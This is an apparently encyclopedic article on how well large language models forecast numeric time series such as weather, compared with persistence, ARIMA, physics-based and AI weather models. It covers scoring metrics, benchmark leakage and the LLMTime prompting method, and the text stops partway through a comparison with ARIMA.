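# Large language models as time-series forecasters, compared with physics-based and statistical models

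## Forecasting a measured series and the kinds of model compared

A time series is a list of measurements of one quantity in the order in which they occurred, such as the rain in a gauge each day, the flow of a river each hour, or the noon temperature at an airport. Forecasting it means estimating how the list will continue. Meteorologists and statisticians have long done this with the equations of physics or with short formulas fitted to past values. Large language models, the general-purpose networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are a newer option. They predict text, and numbers can be written as text, so a user can paste in past measurements and ask for the next ones. Most research on how good these forecasts are, and how they compare with those from other methods, dates from 2023 onward.

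### One temperature series

In an invented example, a weather station records each day's highest temperature. It is mid-May, when the average high is 19 °C, and the last five days' highs were 17, 18, 21, 23 and 24 °C. The task is to forecast the highs for the next ten days.

The lead time of a forecast is the time between issuing it and the moment it predicts. A forecast issued on Monday for Thursday has a lead time of three days. A ten-day forecast contains ten daily forecasts of very unequal difficulty, and a single average error can hide the fact that a model does well on the first day and badly afterwards.

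Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, write the general task as estimating p(y(T+1), …, y(T+H) | I(T)), the probability of the next H values given the information I available at time T. That information can include past values, covariates (other measured quantities that may help, such as air pressure at the station), and text, such as a note that the station stands on a coast with a strong sea breeze.

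A point forecast gives one number per day, say 22 °C for Thursday. A probabilistic forecast gives a range or a whole distribution. An 80% prediction interval of 18 to 26 °C, as the textbook section *Forecasting data and methods* uses the term, should contain Thursday's temperature with a probability of 80%. Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* that separate intervals for each day carry no information about how temperatures on different days are related. To estimate the chance of a heatwave, such as five hot days in a row, a model has to produce whole possible sequences.

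### Persistence and climatology

Two very simple forecasts serve as baselines for judging the others. Persistence repeats the latest value, so it gives 24 °C for all ten days. Meteorologists use it as a standard of comparison, "especially for very short projections" (Glossary of Meteorology, *persistence forecast*). Climatology ignores the current weather and uses the historical statistics of the place (Glossary of Meteorology, *Climatological forecast*). For the station it gives 19 °C, or, as a probabilistic forecast, the spread of all mid-May temperatures on record.

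Damped persistence lies between them. It starts from today's departure from normal, here 5 degrees, and shrinks it as the lead time grows. climpred's *Reference Forecasts*, the documentation of a software package for checking climate predictions, gives the formula as v(t) = v(0)·e^(−αt). With α at 0.3 per day, the forecast is 22.7 °C for tomorrow, 21.0 °C for the third day and 19.6 °C for the seventh.

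Which of these is hardest to beat depends on the correlation ρ between today's departure from normal and the departure some days later. If the departures have variance σ², climatology has a mean squared error of σ² and persistence has one of 2σ²(1 − ρ), so persistence is better only when ρ is above one half. If the station's correlation fades at the same rate as the damping above, ρ is 0.74 after one day, 0.55 after two and 0.41 after three, so persistence is better for the first two days and climatology is better from the third day on. Damped persistence, which here multiplies today's departure by ρ, has a mean squared error of σ²(1 − ρ²), lower than either.

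*Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, a paper on forecast scoring, traces these results back more than thirty years before its own publication and says they had hardly affected practice. They matter a good deal for language models, because a table of averages would also beat persistence at a lead time of seven days.

### Five kinds of forecaster

**Statistical models** take in the past values of a series and have few parameters, which are estimated from that same series. Damped persistence becomes a first-order autoregression, a regression of each day on the day before, when α is estimated from the station's own record. ARIMA models add further past values, past forecast errors and the differences between successive values. Exponential smoothing (ETS) averages past values, giving older ones less weight. Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024), in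 *Chronos*, call such methods local because each series gets its own model. A vector autoregression forecasts several series together, but Chen and Wang calculate that it has p²L coefficients for p series and L past steps, so ten neighbouring stations with a week of history need 700. Statistical models output a number for each day, usually with an interval around it. Many comparisons also include small neural networks such as DeepAR or PatchTST, which have more parameters and learn from all the series in a dataset at once, but must still be trained on the dataset they will forecast.

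**Physics-based models** start from an estimate of temperature, wind, pressure and moisture throughout the atmosphere at one moment, called the initial state, rather than from the station's record. At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), data assimilation produces this estimate by combining observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short-range forecast, according to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026). The model then solves equations of motion, heat and moisture forward in time. ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) also contains models of the ocean and its waves, according to the centre's user guide. It produces global maps, from which a user reads off the value nearest the station. *MAUSAM* (2025), a study of monsoon forecasts, used two IFS products for 2022: a single high-resolution forecast on a 9 km grid up to 10 days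 ahead, and an ensemble of 50 forecasts on an 18 km grid up to 15 days ahead. The spread of an ensemble turns the output into a probabilistic forecast. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues note in *GraphCast* (2022) that more historical data does not by itself make a physics-based model more accurate; specialists have to improve its equations and algorithms.

**AI weather models** also start from the state of the whole atmosphere, but they replace the equations with a network trained on decades of past weather. Google DeepMind's GraphCast takes in two global states six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. Each state has 227 values at each of about a million grid points, or some 236 million numbers in all. The model then uses its prediction as input for the next step, and forty steps make a ten-day forecast. Lam and colleagues developed it on data for 1979 to 2017 from ERA5,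 a reconstruction of past weather (a reanalysis) that combines old observations with a physics-based model. ECMWF's own AI weather model, AIFS, also works in six-hour steps. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues trained it on ERA5 for 1979 to 2022 and then on the centre's operational analyses for 2016 to 2022 (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). It has run operationally since 25 February 2025, but it still depends on the physics-based system for the analysis that provides its starting state. An ensemble version with 51 members followed in July 2025, according to *Beyond Resolution* (2025), a study of weather data for Alpine energy. ECMWF is also testing a system that forecasts directly from observations, without such an analysis.

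**Time-series foundation models** again take only a list of numbers as input. Developers train a network such as Chronos, TimesFM or Moirai on a large, mixed collection of series (sales, electricity use, traffic, weather) and then apply it to new ones. The network takes the station's past temperatures and produces a forecast, usually a probabilistic one, without first being fitted to that station. This is commonly called zero-shot forecasting, which means that the model has not been trained on the new series or its dataset. Some authors use the term less strictly. Chen and Wang mean only that nobody re-estimates the model's parameters for the new series, and they treat whether its data were in the training collection as a separate question. The difference matters for weather because many station records are public and may well be in a model's training data.

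**General-purpose language models** take in text and produce text. A program first splits the input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short groups of digits. The model estimates the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones, and produces its answer one token at a time. It is trained on a very large body of writing, of which tables of numbers are a small part. To forecast the station's temperature, a user writes the past values as digits and reads the model's continuation back as numbers. Repeating the request many times gives a spread of possible futures. The prompt can also include information that an ordinary statistical model cannot use directly, such as a plain-language statement that the values are daily maxima in degrees Celsius at a coastal station and that a cold front is due on Wednesday.

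| Kind | Takes in | Built or trained on | Puts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model (ARIMA, ETS) | Past values of the series | A formula with few parameters, fitted to that series | A value per step, usually with an interval |
| Physics-based model (IFS) | The estimated state of the whole atmosphere | Equations of motion, heat and moisture | Global maps of many variables, singly or as an ensemble |
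| AI weather model (GraphCast, AIFS) | One or two recent global states | Decades of gridded weather records | Global maps of many variables, singly or as an ensemble |
| Time-series foundation model (Chronos, TimesFM, Moirai) | Past values of any series | Many series from many fields | Usually a distribution or quantiles per step |
| General-purpose language model (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama) | Text, including numbers written as digits | Mainly text | Text, from which a user reads the numbers |

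### What "AI forecast" can mean

Three of the five kinds are neural networks, and journalists call all of them AI. Early in 2026 an office of the US National Weather Service posted a forecast map with invented towns in Idaho, among them "Whata Bod". The map was an AI-generated picture for social media and had nothing to do with the forecast model, according to Ars Technica's *The weather and climate science AI revolution isn't revolutionary* (2026), but a reader who has heard that "AI" now forecasts the weather could easily connect the two. Lerner and Cerf, writing for the University of California, compare neural weather models with ChatGPT to explain that neither has the laws of physics built in. The analogy is reasonable, but readers could easily take it to mean that the models are related. Most modelers prefer the term "machine learning-based" forecasts, according to the scientist interviewed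 in Texas A&M's *Five questions: how AI is shaping the future of weather forecasting* (2024).

GraphCast's success against a physics-based model is therefore not evidence about ChatGPT's forecasting ability. GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters, does not process text, and starts from the condition of the entire atmosphere. A language model and a weather model can also work in one system, with only the weather model doing the forecasting. *AFDBench* (Singh, Luitel and colleagues, 2026) presents an "AI meteorologist" that writes forecast discussions, the technical commentaries of US weather offices. A language model writes the text using numbers from WeatherNext 2, Google's AI weather model.

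Researchers' own papers also blur the distinction between language models and models trained only on time series, most often when discussing Chronos. Ansari and colleagues built Chronos by training the architecture of an existing language model, T5, from scratch on time series. They scale each series, sort its values into a fixed set of bins and treat each bin as a token, so that a temperature of 24 °C becomes something like a word in a small vocabulary. The subtitle of their paper, "Learning the Language of Time Series", uses "language" as a metaphor, since Chronos was not trained on text and cannot answer questions.

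*Improving Significant Wave Height Prediction Using Chronos Models* (Zhai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes Chronos as an architecture powered by a large language model and lists "Large language models" among its keywords. Yet its inputs are wave heights from five buoys, with records of 15 to 33 years, and its forecasts run from 1 to 120 hours ahead. The study tests Chronos both as released and after further training on the buoy records, and neither version uses text. It therefore evaluates a time-series foundation model and is not evidence about GPT or Claude. "AI wave forecast" can also refer to a weather model, as in *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026), which describes an AI weather model extended to waves over the whole globe. Similarly, *GPTCast* (2024) is subtitled "a weather language model" but applies a GPT-type network to radar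 images of rain.

What a network learned from is a better guide to what kind of model it is than its architecture is. AIFS, for example, contains a transformer, the type of network used in most modern language models, but nobody calls it a language model. Xu and colleagues sort the field in much the same way. Their survey gives the role of the language model in Chronos-2, TimesFM and Moirai as "None", and lists GraphCast among the specialised systems that are not language models.

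### The question in exact form

A general-purpose language model can be given the past values of a series, and perhaps a description of it in words, and used to forecast later values. An assessment of its forecasts needs to report how accurate they are, against which baseline, for which variable and at what lead time. The statement "GPT-4 forecasts temperature well" includes no measure of accuracy, baseline or lead time. The baseline matters because daily temperature has a strong yearly cycle, so a model can look impressive over twelve months merely by making July warmer than January, which climatology already does. The variable matters too, because daily rainfall is zero on many days and then suddenly large, and a model that forecasts temperature well may not forecast rainfall well.

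The choice of baseline also changes what a comparison measures. An ARIMA model and a language model can work from the same column of station temperatures, so comparing them shows which forecasts better from that data. A physics-based model or an AI weather model starts with far more information. Its initial state includes a cold front 800 km to the west, while the station's own temperatures may show no trace of the front until it arrives. If a language model forecasts less accurately than one of these models, the reason may be its limited input rather than the model itself.

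The question should also specify the language model and its date. Many published tests used models from 2023 and 2024, which their developers have since replaced several times. A weak result from one of those models is evidence about that model with the prompt used in the test.

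## How forecasts are scored and what makes a comparison fair

An accuracy measure compares forecasts with outcomes and summarizes the result as one number. Different measures can rank the same forecasts differently, and this is clearer with rainfall than with temperature. Papers on language models mostly use measures from general time-series research, while hydrologists and meteorologists have some of their own, so comparing the two literatures requires both sets.

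### Errors, skill and events

In the formulas below, f(i) is the forecast for day i, y(i) is the value the instrument recorded, and n is the number of days.

The mean absolute error, MAE = (1/n) Σ |f(i) − y(i)|, is the average size of the errors. The root mean square error, RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (f(i) − y(i))²], squares each error before averaging, so one error of 10 °C counts as much as a hundred errors of 1 °C. Both are in the units of the quantity being forecast, such as degrees or millimetres. Machine-learning papers often report the mean squared error (MSE), which is the RMSE before the square root is taken. The choice between absolute and squared errors affects what a forecaster should predict, because the mean of the possible values has the lowest expected RMSE and the median has the lowest expected MAE. The mean and median are usually close for temperature, but for daily rainfall at a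 place where it rains one day in ten, the median is zero and the mean is higher.

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) makes errors comparable across series with different units. It divides the MAE by the average change from one value to the next in the T past values: MASE = MAE / [(1/(T − 1)) Σ |y(t) − y(t − 1)|]. The divisor is the average error of a one-step persistence forecast over those values. The five daily highs of the invented station (17, 18, 21, 23 and 24 °C) changed by 1.75 °C a day on average, so a forecast with an MAE of 2.1 °C has a MASE of 1.2. A ten-day forecast with that score could still be better than persistence, because the divisor is a one-day error and persistence gets worse with lead time. According to *Beyond Holistic Models* (2026), a benchmark study of forecasting networks, most earlier work uses MSE and MAE for long horizons, and MASE and two related measures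 for short ones.

A skill score compares a forecast's error E with that of a baseline: skill = 1 − E/E(baseline). A score of 0.3 means that the forecast's error is 30% lower than the baseline's, and a negative score means that the forecast is worse than the baseline. Hydrologists use a special case for river flow, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency: NSE = 1 − Σ (f(i) − y(i))² / Σ (y(i) − ȳ)², where f(i) is the forecast, y(i) is the observation, and ȳ is the average of the observations in the test period. Using ȳ as the baseline is odd because nobody knows it in advance. It is also easy to beat on a river with a large spring flood every year.

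The correlation coefficient, r = Σ (f(i) − f̄)(y(i) − ȳ) / √[Σ (f(i) − f̄)² · Σ (y(i) − ȳ)²], measures whether forecasts f and observations y rise and fall together. It does not measure bias, so a forecast that is always 5 °C too warm can have a correlation of 1. Meteorologists often calculate it on departures from climatology so that forecasts get no credit for reproducing the yearly cycle.

Users of rain forecasts often care about events, such as days with more than 10 mm. The critical success index is CSI = H / (H + M + F), where H is the number of hits (events forecast and observed), M the number of misses (observed only) and F the number of false alarms (forecast only). Correctly forecast dry days are not counted, so a forecaster in a dry climate cannot score well by never forecasting rain.

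### Ten days with one storm

Suppose it rains only on day 6 of a ten-day period, when 20 mm falls. The table gives the scores of four forecasts, where an event is a day with at least 10 mm of rain.

| Forecast | RMSE (mm) | MAE (mm) | NSE | CSI, same day | CSI, within one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm every day | 6.0 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No rain on any day | 6.3 | 2.0 | −0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 mm on day 7 only | 8.9 | 4.0 | −1.22 | 0 | 1 |
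| 6.7 mm on each of days 5, 6 and 7 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |

The third forecast has the right number of storms and the right amount of rain, but the worst RMSE, MAE and NSE of the four. Its storm comes a day late, so these scores count the error twice, once for the missing 20 mm on day 6 and once for the extra 20 mm on day 7. Its correlation with the observations is −0.11, while correlation is undefined for the first two forecasts because they never vary. A strict event score does not help the third forecast either, but if a forecast within one day of the event counts as a hit, it gets a perfect score and the other three get zero.

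The right verdict depends on the use. A large reservoir's operator would much prefer the late-storm forecast to a forecast of no rain, but the late-storm forecast is useless to the organiser of an outdoor event on day 6. The tester also has to fix the tolerance and the threshold beforehand. With a threshold of 1 mm, the constant 2 mm forecast gets one hit and nine false alarms, so its same-day CSI is 0.1, higher than that of the late-storm forecast.

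The fourth forecast has the lowest RMSE, although it spreads the storm into three days of moderate rain, which did not occur. *ACE Metric* (2024), a paper on scoring weather forecasts, describes the same effect in weather maps: MSE and RMSE improve when a model averages its predictions, and data-driven global models have often had lower errors than operational models because they produced blurred maps. A low RMSE is therefore weak evidence that a model can forecast storms.

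One remedy is to score heavy rain separately. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *How Effective Are Time-Series Models for Rainfall Nowcasting?*, tested some twenty networks on rain one to three hours ahead. At their main example station, 71% of the 15-minute values were zero, so they also calculated MSE and MAE for only the intervals with more than 2 mm. This shows whether a model can produce large values, but it leaves out false alarms. A model that always forecast heavy rain would score well, so the result is meaningful only alongside the score for all intervals.

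### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score applies to yes-or-no events: BS = (1/n) Σ (p(i) − o(i))², where p(i) is the forecast probability of event i, and o(i) is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and forecasting 50% every time gives 0.25. The Brier score is proper, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports results as a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √BS), which gives 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for constant 50% forecasts.

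The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares a whole forecast distribution with the observed value y. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most x, then CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx, where 1(x ≥ y) is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. For a set of sampled forecasts, such as an ensemble or repeated answers from a language model, the CRPS is the average distance between the samples and the observation minus half the average distance between pairs of samples. The score has the same units as the measurement and equals the absolute error for a single-number forecast, so a tester can put point and probabilistic forecasts in the same table.

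The forecaster who foresaw the storm would have scored better by giving probabilities. Suppose the forecaster was sure of one 20 mm storm but not of the day, and gave days 5, 6 and 7 a chance of one third each. The Brier score is then 0.067, compared with 0.09 for a climatological 10% every day, 0.10 for certain dryness and 0.20 for a certain storm on day 7. The CRPS values, in the same order, are 1.3, 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 mm. The skill score relative to climatology is 0.26 on both measures. Tests that require one number per day from a language model cannot measure this skill, because the model has no way to express doubt about timing.

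### The "Weather" dataset

Many papers on forecasting networks, including networks that contain a language model, report results on a public dataset called "Weather". According to *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026), it contains 21 variables, including air temperature, humidity and wind speed, which a station at the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry in Jena, Germany, recorded every ten minutes throughout 2020. The name is ambiguous, and the survey *Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) lists the Jena data as "Weather2", alongside a "Weather1" with hourly records from almost 1,600 places in the United States.

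*FreqLite* (2026) follows the usual procedure. The first 70% of the year is for training, the next 10% for tuning and the last 20% for testing. Each variable is normalised by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. A model forecasts all the variables 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps ahead, which is 16 hours, 32 hours, 56 hours or 5 days. The score is the MSE or MAE on the normalised values, averaged over all steps and variables.

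*Time-MoE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports typical results. Its largest time-series foundation model, which was not trained on the dataset, has an MSE of 0.157 at 96 steps and 0.405 at 720. The square root of 0.157 is about 0.4, so the typical error at 96 steps is about 0.4 standard deviations, pooled across 21 quantities.

The scores in the Weather tables can't be converted into a statement such as "2 °C RMSE on day 3". Multiplying a score by the standard deviation of temperature would work only if the score were for temperature alone, but each score is an average across variables and may combine an easy one such as air pressure with a hard one such as rain. It also averages over lead times. The 720-step score covers everything from ten minutes to five days ahead and is much lower than the error on the fifth day would be. Operational weather forecasts and AI weather models are scored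 separately for each variable and lead time. *WeatherBridge* (2026), for instance, calculates RMSE and anomaly correlation this way, and weights each grid point by the area it represents.

The reference level is also low. A forecaster who always repeated the training average would have a normalised MSE of roughly 1, and that average ignores even the difference between day and night. The test period is short. *What If We Let Forecasting Forget?* (2026) lists 10,540 ten-minute steps, or about 73 days. The split is chronological, so the test period runs from about 20 October to 31 December 2020. The training data end in September and include no earlier autumn, so they cannot be used to calculate a climatology for the test season.

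Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers who use a single target variable from this dataset typically choose the last column, carbon dioxide concentration, so a good score on "Weather" may have nothing to do with the weather. Chen and Liu (2026), in *CATF*, found that this column contains 50 entries of −9999, a code for missing data, all in the training part. The real values average 425 parts per million (ppm) with a standard deviation of 18.5 ppm, but the codes raise the standard deviation to 359 ppm. A normalised error of 0.5, which sounds moderate, is then about 180 ppm. A flat line at 425 ppm would look almost perfect, with a normalised MSE of about 0.003 on data that vary as much as the real training values. Chen and Liu avoid the problem by converting forecasts back to ppm before scoring them. Scored this way at 96 steps, the trained networks iTransformer and Autoformer have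 RMSEs of about 14 ppm and 200 ppm respectively.

Researchers can still use these scores to rank two networks run in the same way on the same data. The scores give very little evidence of how either network's forecasts would compare with a weather service's.

### Leakage

A comparison is unfair if a model was trained on the test data. Shi and colleagues omit the Weather score of Google's TimesFM from their table because TimesFM was trained on that dataset. *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (2023), which introduced TimesFM, lists Weather in the model's training data as 42 series recorded every ten minutes, with 2,213,232 points in total, or about a year per series.

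Such overlaps are common. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) identified 401 datasets used with 22 of these models, and only 6% had never been part of any model's training or fine-tuning. Renaming and resampling make overlaps hard to find. The same electricity records, for example, circulate under three names. Overlap can change scores substantially. The paper cites an experiment with two versions of the model Moirai, one of which had 0.1% of the test data in its training data. That version's average percentage error was 8 points lower at short horizons and 29 points lower at long ones, and the largest model size improved most. The two versions also differed in the rest of their training data, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

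Leakage can also be indirect. In another experiment that Meyer and colleagues describe, a model forecast metro ridership in Madrid without being trained on any metro data. Its MAE was 248 when its training data included bus, road and train figures from the test period, and 439 when those figures stopped before the test period. This is a serious problem for weather because nearby stations record the same fronts. If a model is trained on one station's records for 2021, they can leak information about a station 30 km away in the same year, even if the second station's records are held back. Meyer and colleagues conclude that test data should be new and should all date from after the latest training data of any model in the comparison. *Bi-level Heterogeneous Learning for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) partly meets this standard with hourly records from 15 weather stations, obtained from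 industry partners, that do not overlap with the training data in place or time.

The training text of general-purpose language models may also include the test data, and this is harder to check because developers rarely publish that text. The TimesFM paper compares its model with LLMTime, a method for having GPT-3 continue numbers written as text. LLMTime was among the best on eight well-known series, but many blog posts use those series as illustrations, and the paper says contamination cannot be ruled out.

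A language model that can search the web may also simply find the answer. This happens when researchers backtest, that is, ask about past dates as if they were still in the future. Murphy built a search-based forecaster for yes-or-no questions and tested it on questions dated 26 October and 9 November 2025, with four layers of defence against leaks:

1. The search engine returns only pages dated before the forecast date.
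2. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads each result and discards any that contains later information, since a page with an old date may have newer text.
3. Tools that fetch data series cut them off at the forecast date.
4. The system blocks web addresses that could show the outcome, such as the page on which the question was settled.

To guard against what the forecasting models might remember, Murphy used only models whose stated training cutoff came before the questions.

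Murphy then had a third model, Grok 4.1 Fast, check 2,272 search results from the first set of questions. It classified 341 as leaks. The filter had caught 320 of these, and the other 21 made up 1.5% of the results that reached the forecaster. The filter also removed 577 (about 30%) of the harmless results, including a page on typical June weather in Dijon that was rejected because it mentioned June 2025.

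The 1.5% figure is low, but it slightly understates the risk of leakage. One leaked page can reveal the answer to a question, and at least one flagged result got through on 14 of the 76 questions that used web search (18%). Murphy did not measure how much those pages changed the forecasts. The judge was another language model, no human checked its verdicts, and some of its flags were wrong. Murphy also notes that a model may have learned from information published after its stated cutoff, and that the third layer does not undo revisions to old data. Weather services sometimes correct station records later, so a series cut off at the right date can still contain values that no forecaster had at the time.

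Questions about events that have not happened yet avoid all of this. The cost is having to wait for the outcomes.

### Test periods, baselines and inputs

Even without leakage, a result may rest on too few cases. Running a language model on every window of a long test set takes a lot of compute, so the TimesFM paper compared all methods on only the last window of each of its electricity-transformer series. For weather, one window may cover only a quiet week. Rolling the start date through the test period is better, but overlapping windows are not independent. The 73 test days of the Weather dataset, for example, contain only about fifteen separate five-day periods. The choice of datasets can also change which model appears best. Meyer and colleagues cite a finding that 46% of the models in a benchmark could be made to look like the best by hand-picking four test sets.

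Chance differences between training runs add more noise. Chen and Liu compared networks with and without their method, using five runs each. The average error was lower with the method in 162 of 200 comparisons, but the improvement was statistically significant in only 91. Scoring all methods on the same cases helps. In Murphy's tests, differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, so two systems that answer different questions are hard to compare.

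A weak baseline can make almost any model look skilful. At the invented station, with the variance of the departures from normal set to 1, the formulas given earlier produce three-day-ahead MSEs of 1.19 for persistence, 1.00 for climatology and 0.83 for damped persistence. A language model with an MSE of 0.85 would have a skill of 28% against persistence, 15% against climatology and −2% against damped persistence. All three figures would be correct, but only the last shows that a one-line formula is slightly better than the language model. The TimesFM paper divides each MAE by that of a forecast that repeats the last value, which gives a useful common scale. For hourly temperature, though, this baseline can predict mid-afternoon temperatures all night, and a forecast that repeats the value from the same hour yesterday would be much harder to beat. The Time-MoE tables include neither persistence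 nor climatology, so a reader cannot tell whether any of the models is better than both.

Finally, the models in a comparison often have different information. On the Weather dataset, the customary input is 96 steps, or 16 hours, which is less than a full day. Shi and colleagues gave their model between 512 and 3,072 steps, or up to three weeks, and took most of the scores for the trained networks from an earlier paper, so the models may not have had the same length of history. A longer input is a legitimate advantage if the model can use it, but the scores then reflect both the model and its input length.

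A physics-based model starts with far more information than a language model, but it forecasts an average over a grid cell, which may lie 200 m higher than the station. That difference alone can make the forecast a degree or more too cold. A language model given the station's past readings in its prompt does not have this error. A fair test would first correct the physics-based forecast using the same readings, as weather services routinely do, and would give every statistical baseline the full history that the language model received.

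## Asking a language model to continue a series written as text

*Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMTime, a method that forecasts a series by having a language model continue its numbers as text. The prompt contains only numbers and separators, whereas an earlier method, PromptCast, put the values into an English sentence and asked for the next ones. LLMTime had lower errors than PromptCast with both GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 70B, and several later studies take it as their starting point.

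### From temperatures to text and back

The five highs from the invented station (17, 18, 21, 23 and 24 °C) are enough to show the steps.

1. Shift and scale the values, so that x becomes (x − b)/a. The shift is b = min − β(max − min), and a is the α-percentile of the shifted values. With α and β both set to 0.5, b is 13.5 °C and a is 7.5 °C, and the five highs become 0.467, 0.600, 1.000, 1.267 and 1.400.
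2. Round to a fixed number of decimals, here two, and drop the decimal point. This gives 47, 60, 100, 127 and 140.
3. Write the numbers as text with a comma after each. For GPT-3, also put a space between digits: "4 7 , 6 0 , 1 0 0 , 1 2 7 , 1 4 0 ,".
4. Have the model continue this text many times, for example 20, with some randomness in each continuation.
5. Convert the continuations back to degrees by restoring the decimal point, multiplying by 7.5 and adding 13.5.
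6. For each day, use the median of the samples as the point forecast and their quantiles as the range.

If five continuations began with 128, 136, 141, 148 and 155, those numbers would stand for 23.1, 23.7, 24.1, 24.6 and 25.1 °C, and tomorrow's point forecast would be 24.1 °C. Each continuation covers all ten days, so a user can also count how many contain five hot days in a row.

One unit of the rounded numbers is 0.075 °C, so rounding loses little precision here, although small differences grow in chaotic systems, as a later section explains. The first step scales a percentile of the past values to 1, rather than the largest value, so that the prompt includes some numbers above 1. These numbers have an extra digit, and the model can follow that pattern to forecast values higher than any in the prompt.

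Gruver and colleagues chose α, β and the number of decimals separately for many of their series. They held back the last part of each history and kept the settings under which the model gave the held-back values the highest probability. So although the method is zero-shot, its format could be tuned to the series.

Only about 300 observations fit into a GPT-3 prompt. For daily temperatures that is ten months, so the prompt cannot cover a full yearly cycle. Newer models accept much longer prompts.

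### How tokenisers split numbers

GPT-3's tokeniser makes tokens from character sequences that are common in text, and it splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630. Changing a single digit can change the whole split, so two nearly equal measurements may become quite different tokens. The spaces in step 3 prevent this by making each digit a separate token.

The tokenisers of the LLaMA models already separate all digits. Adding spaces between them made the forecasts worse, perhaps because the text became longer and less like the models' training data. GPT-4 has yet another tokeniser, and the spaces did not work as they had for GPT-3, so Gruver and colleagues left them out. Because a format that suits one model can harm another's forecasts, tests that use the same prompt for several models call for caution.

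### How digits give a probability distribution

If each token is a digit, the probability of a number is the product of the model's next-token probabilities for its digits. Suppose that after the prompt above, the model gives the digit 1 a probability of 0.9, then 4 a probability of 0.4, and then another 1 a probability of 0.1. The probability of 141 is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.036. Strictly, the product should also include the probability of a comma after the last digit, because these digits could be the start of 1410.

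The number 141 stands for all rescaled values from 1.41 to 1.42, or 24.075 to 24.150 °C. Spreading the probability p evenly over that interval gives a density of p × 10ⁿ/a, where n is the number of decimals. Here the density is 0.036 × 100/7.5 = 0.48 per °C. Repeating this calculation for every other number gives a complete forecast distribution.

Such a distribution can have any shape. If a cold front might arrive tomorrow, the forecast can have one peak near 18 °C and another near 25 °C, whereas a normal distribution has only one peak. Gruver and colleagues trained a small network to write numbers digit by digit, using 200 samples from each of several skewed, two-peaked or heavy-tailed distributions. The network matched or beat standard methods of estimating a distribution. This shows that digits are a flexible way to express uncertainty, but it does not show that GPT-3's probabilities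 are accurate.

### LLM Processes

Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024) use a different format in *LLM Processes*. Each line of the prompt contains a pair, such as "5,24" for 24 °C on day 5. They keep the values on their original scale because they suspect that rescaling discards information. For example, 24 is a plausible temperature in May, but a rescaled value such as 140 has no meaning as a temperature. A marker after each value shows the model where the number ends. Since every value has its own date, the user can omit days without a measurement.

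The researchers also found that forecasts were best when the lines of known points were sorted by their distance from the day to be forecast. Adding each forecast value to the prompt before asking for the next worked better than forecasting every day separately.

On a weather series with 50 known points, LLM Processes had a lower MAE than LLMTime when both used Llama-2-7B, and its advantage grew as the researchers removed more of the points. This was a narrow test with a small model. *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) later compared the two methods using GPT-4o, and LLMTime did better on two of three datasets. However, that comparison used a lower-compute version of LLM Processes that requests all the values in one reply.

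### The original results

In 2023, Gruver and colleagues tested LLMTime on 29 datasets from three public collections. Its average MAE was the best or second best on each collection. Its probabilistic results were stronger still, with a better overall CRPS than ARIMA and several neural networks on eight series from Darts, a forecasting software library.

The averages combined very different results, however. On five datasets with many variables each, including Weather, LLMTime was the best method on some and the worst on others. To save money, the researchers scored only the last 96 or 192 steps of each series in these datasets.

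GPT-3 was also tested on three series recorded after its training cutoff (traffic in Istanbul, a share price and Turkish electricity use) to check whether it might have memorised the answers. It remained competitive with the other methods. The evidence is thin because each series had only 30 test values, but it makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for all of LLMTime's success.

Gruver and colleagues attribute the success to language models' bias toward simple, repetitive continuations. A model given 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6 is likely to write 1.0 next, and the same bias lets it continue a seasonal cycle. In one experiment, they fitted formulas of increasing complexity to a noisy version of x + cos x. GPT-3 gave the highest probability to the formulas that balanced a good fit with simplicity.

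More capable language models did not always forecast better. Among models without chat training, those that scored higher on a test of general knowledge and reasoning also forecast better. But GPT-4 had a much worse CRPS than GPT-3, and the chat versions of LLaMA-2 were usually worse than the originals. Gruver and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences made the models worse at estimating uncertainty. Separately, GPT-4 was handicapped by its tokeniser and by an interface that did not provide the probabilities needed to tune the format.

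### LLMTime against ARIMA

GPT-3 only sometimes managed to combine two patterns, such as a trend and a cycle. This weakness is prominent in *An Evaluation of Standard Statistical Models and LLMs on Time Series Forecasting* (Cao and Wang, 2024). They compared LLMTime with ARIMA on 18 real datasets, and ARIMA had the lower MSE on 13. They ran LLMTime with GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the GPT-3 version used earlier.

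One of these datasets gives the monthly number of international airline passengers from 1949 to 1960, which rises steadily and has a strong yearly cycle. Taking the square root of the published errors gives an RMSE of about 102,000 passengers for LLMTime and 49,000 for ARIMA. LLMTime's forecast dropped sharply towards the end, while actual passenger numbers kept rising.

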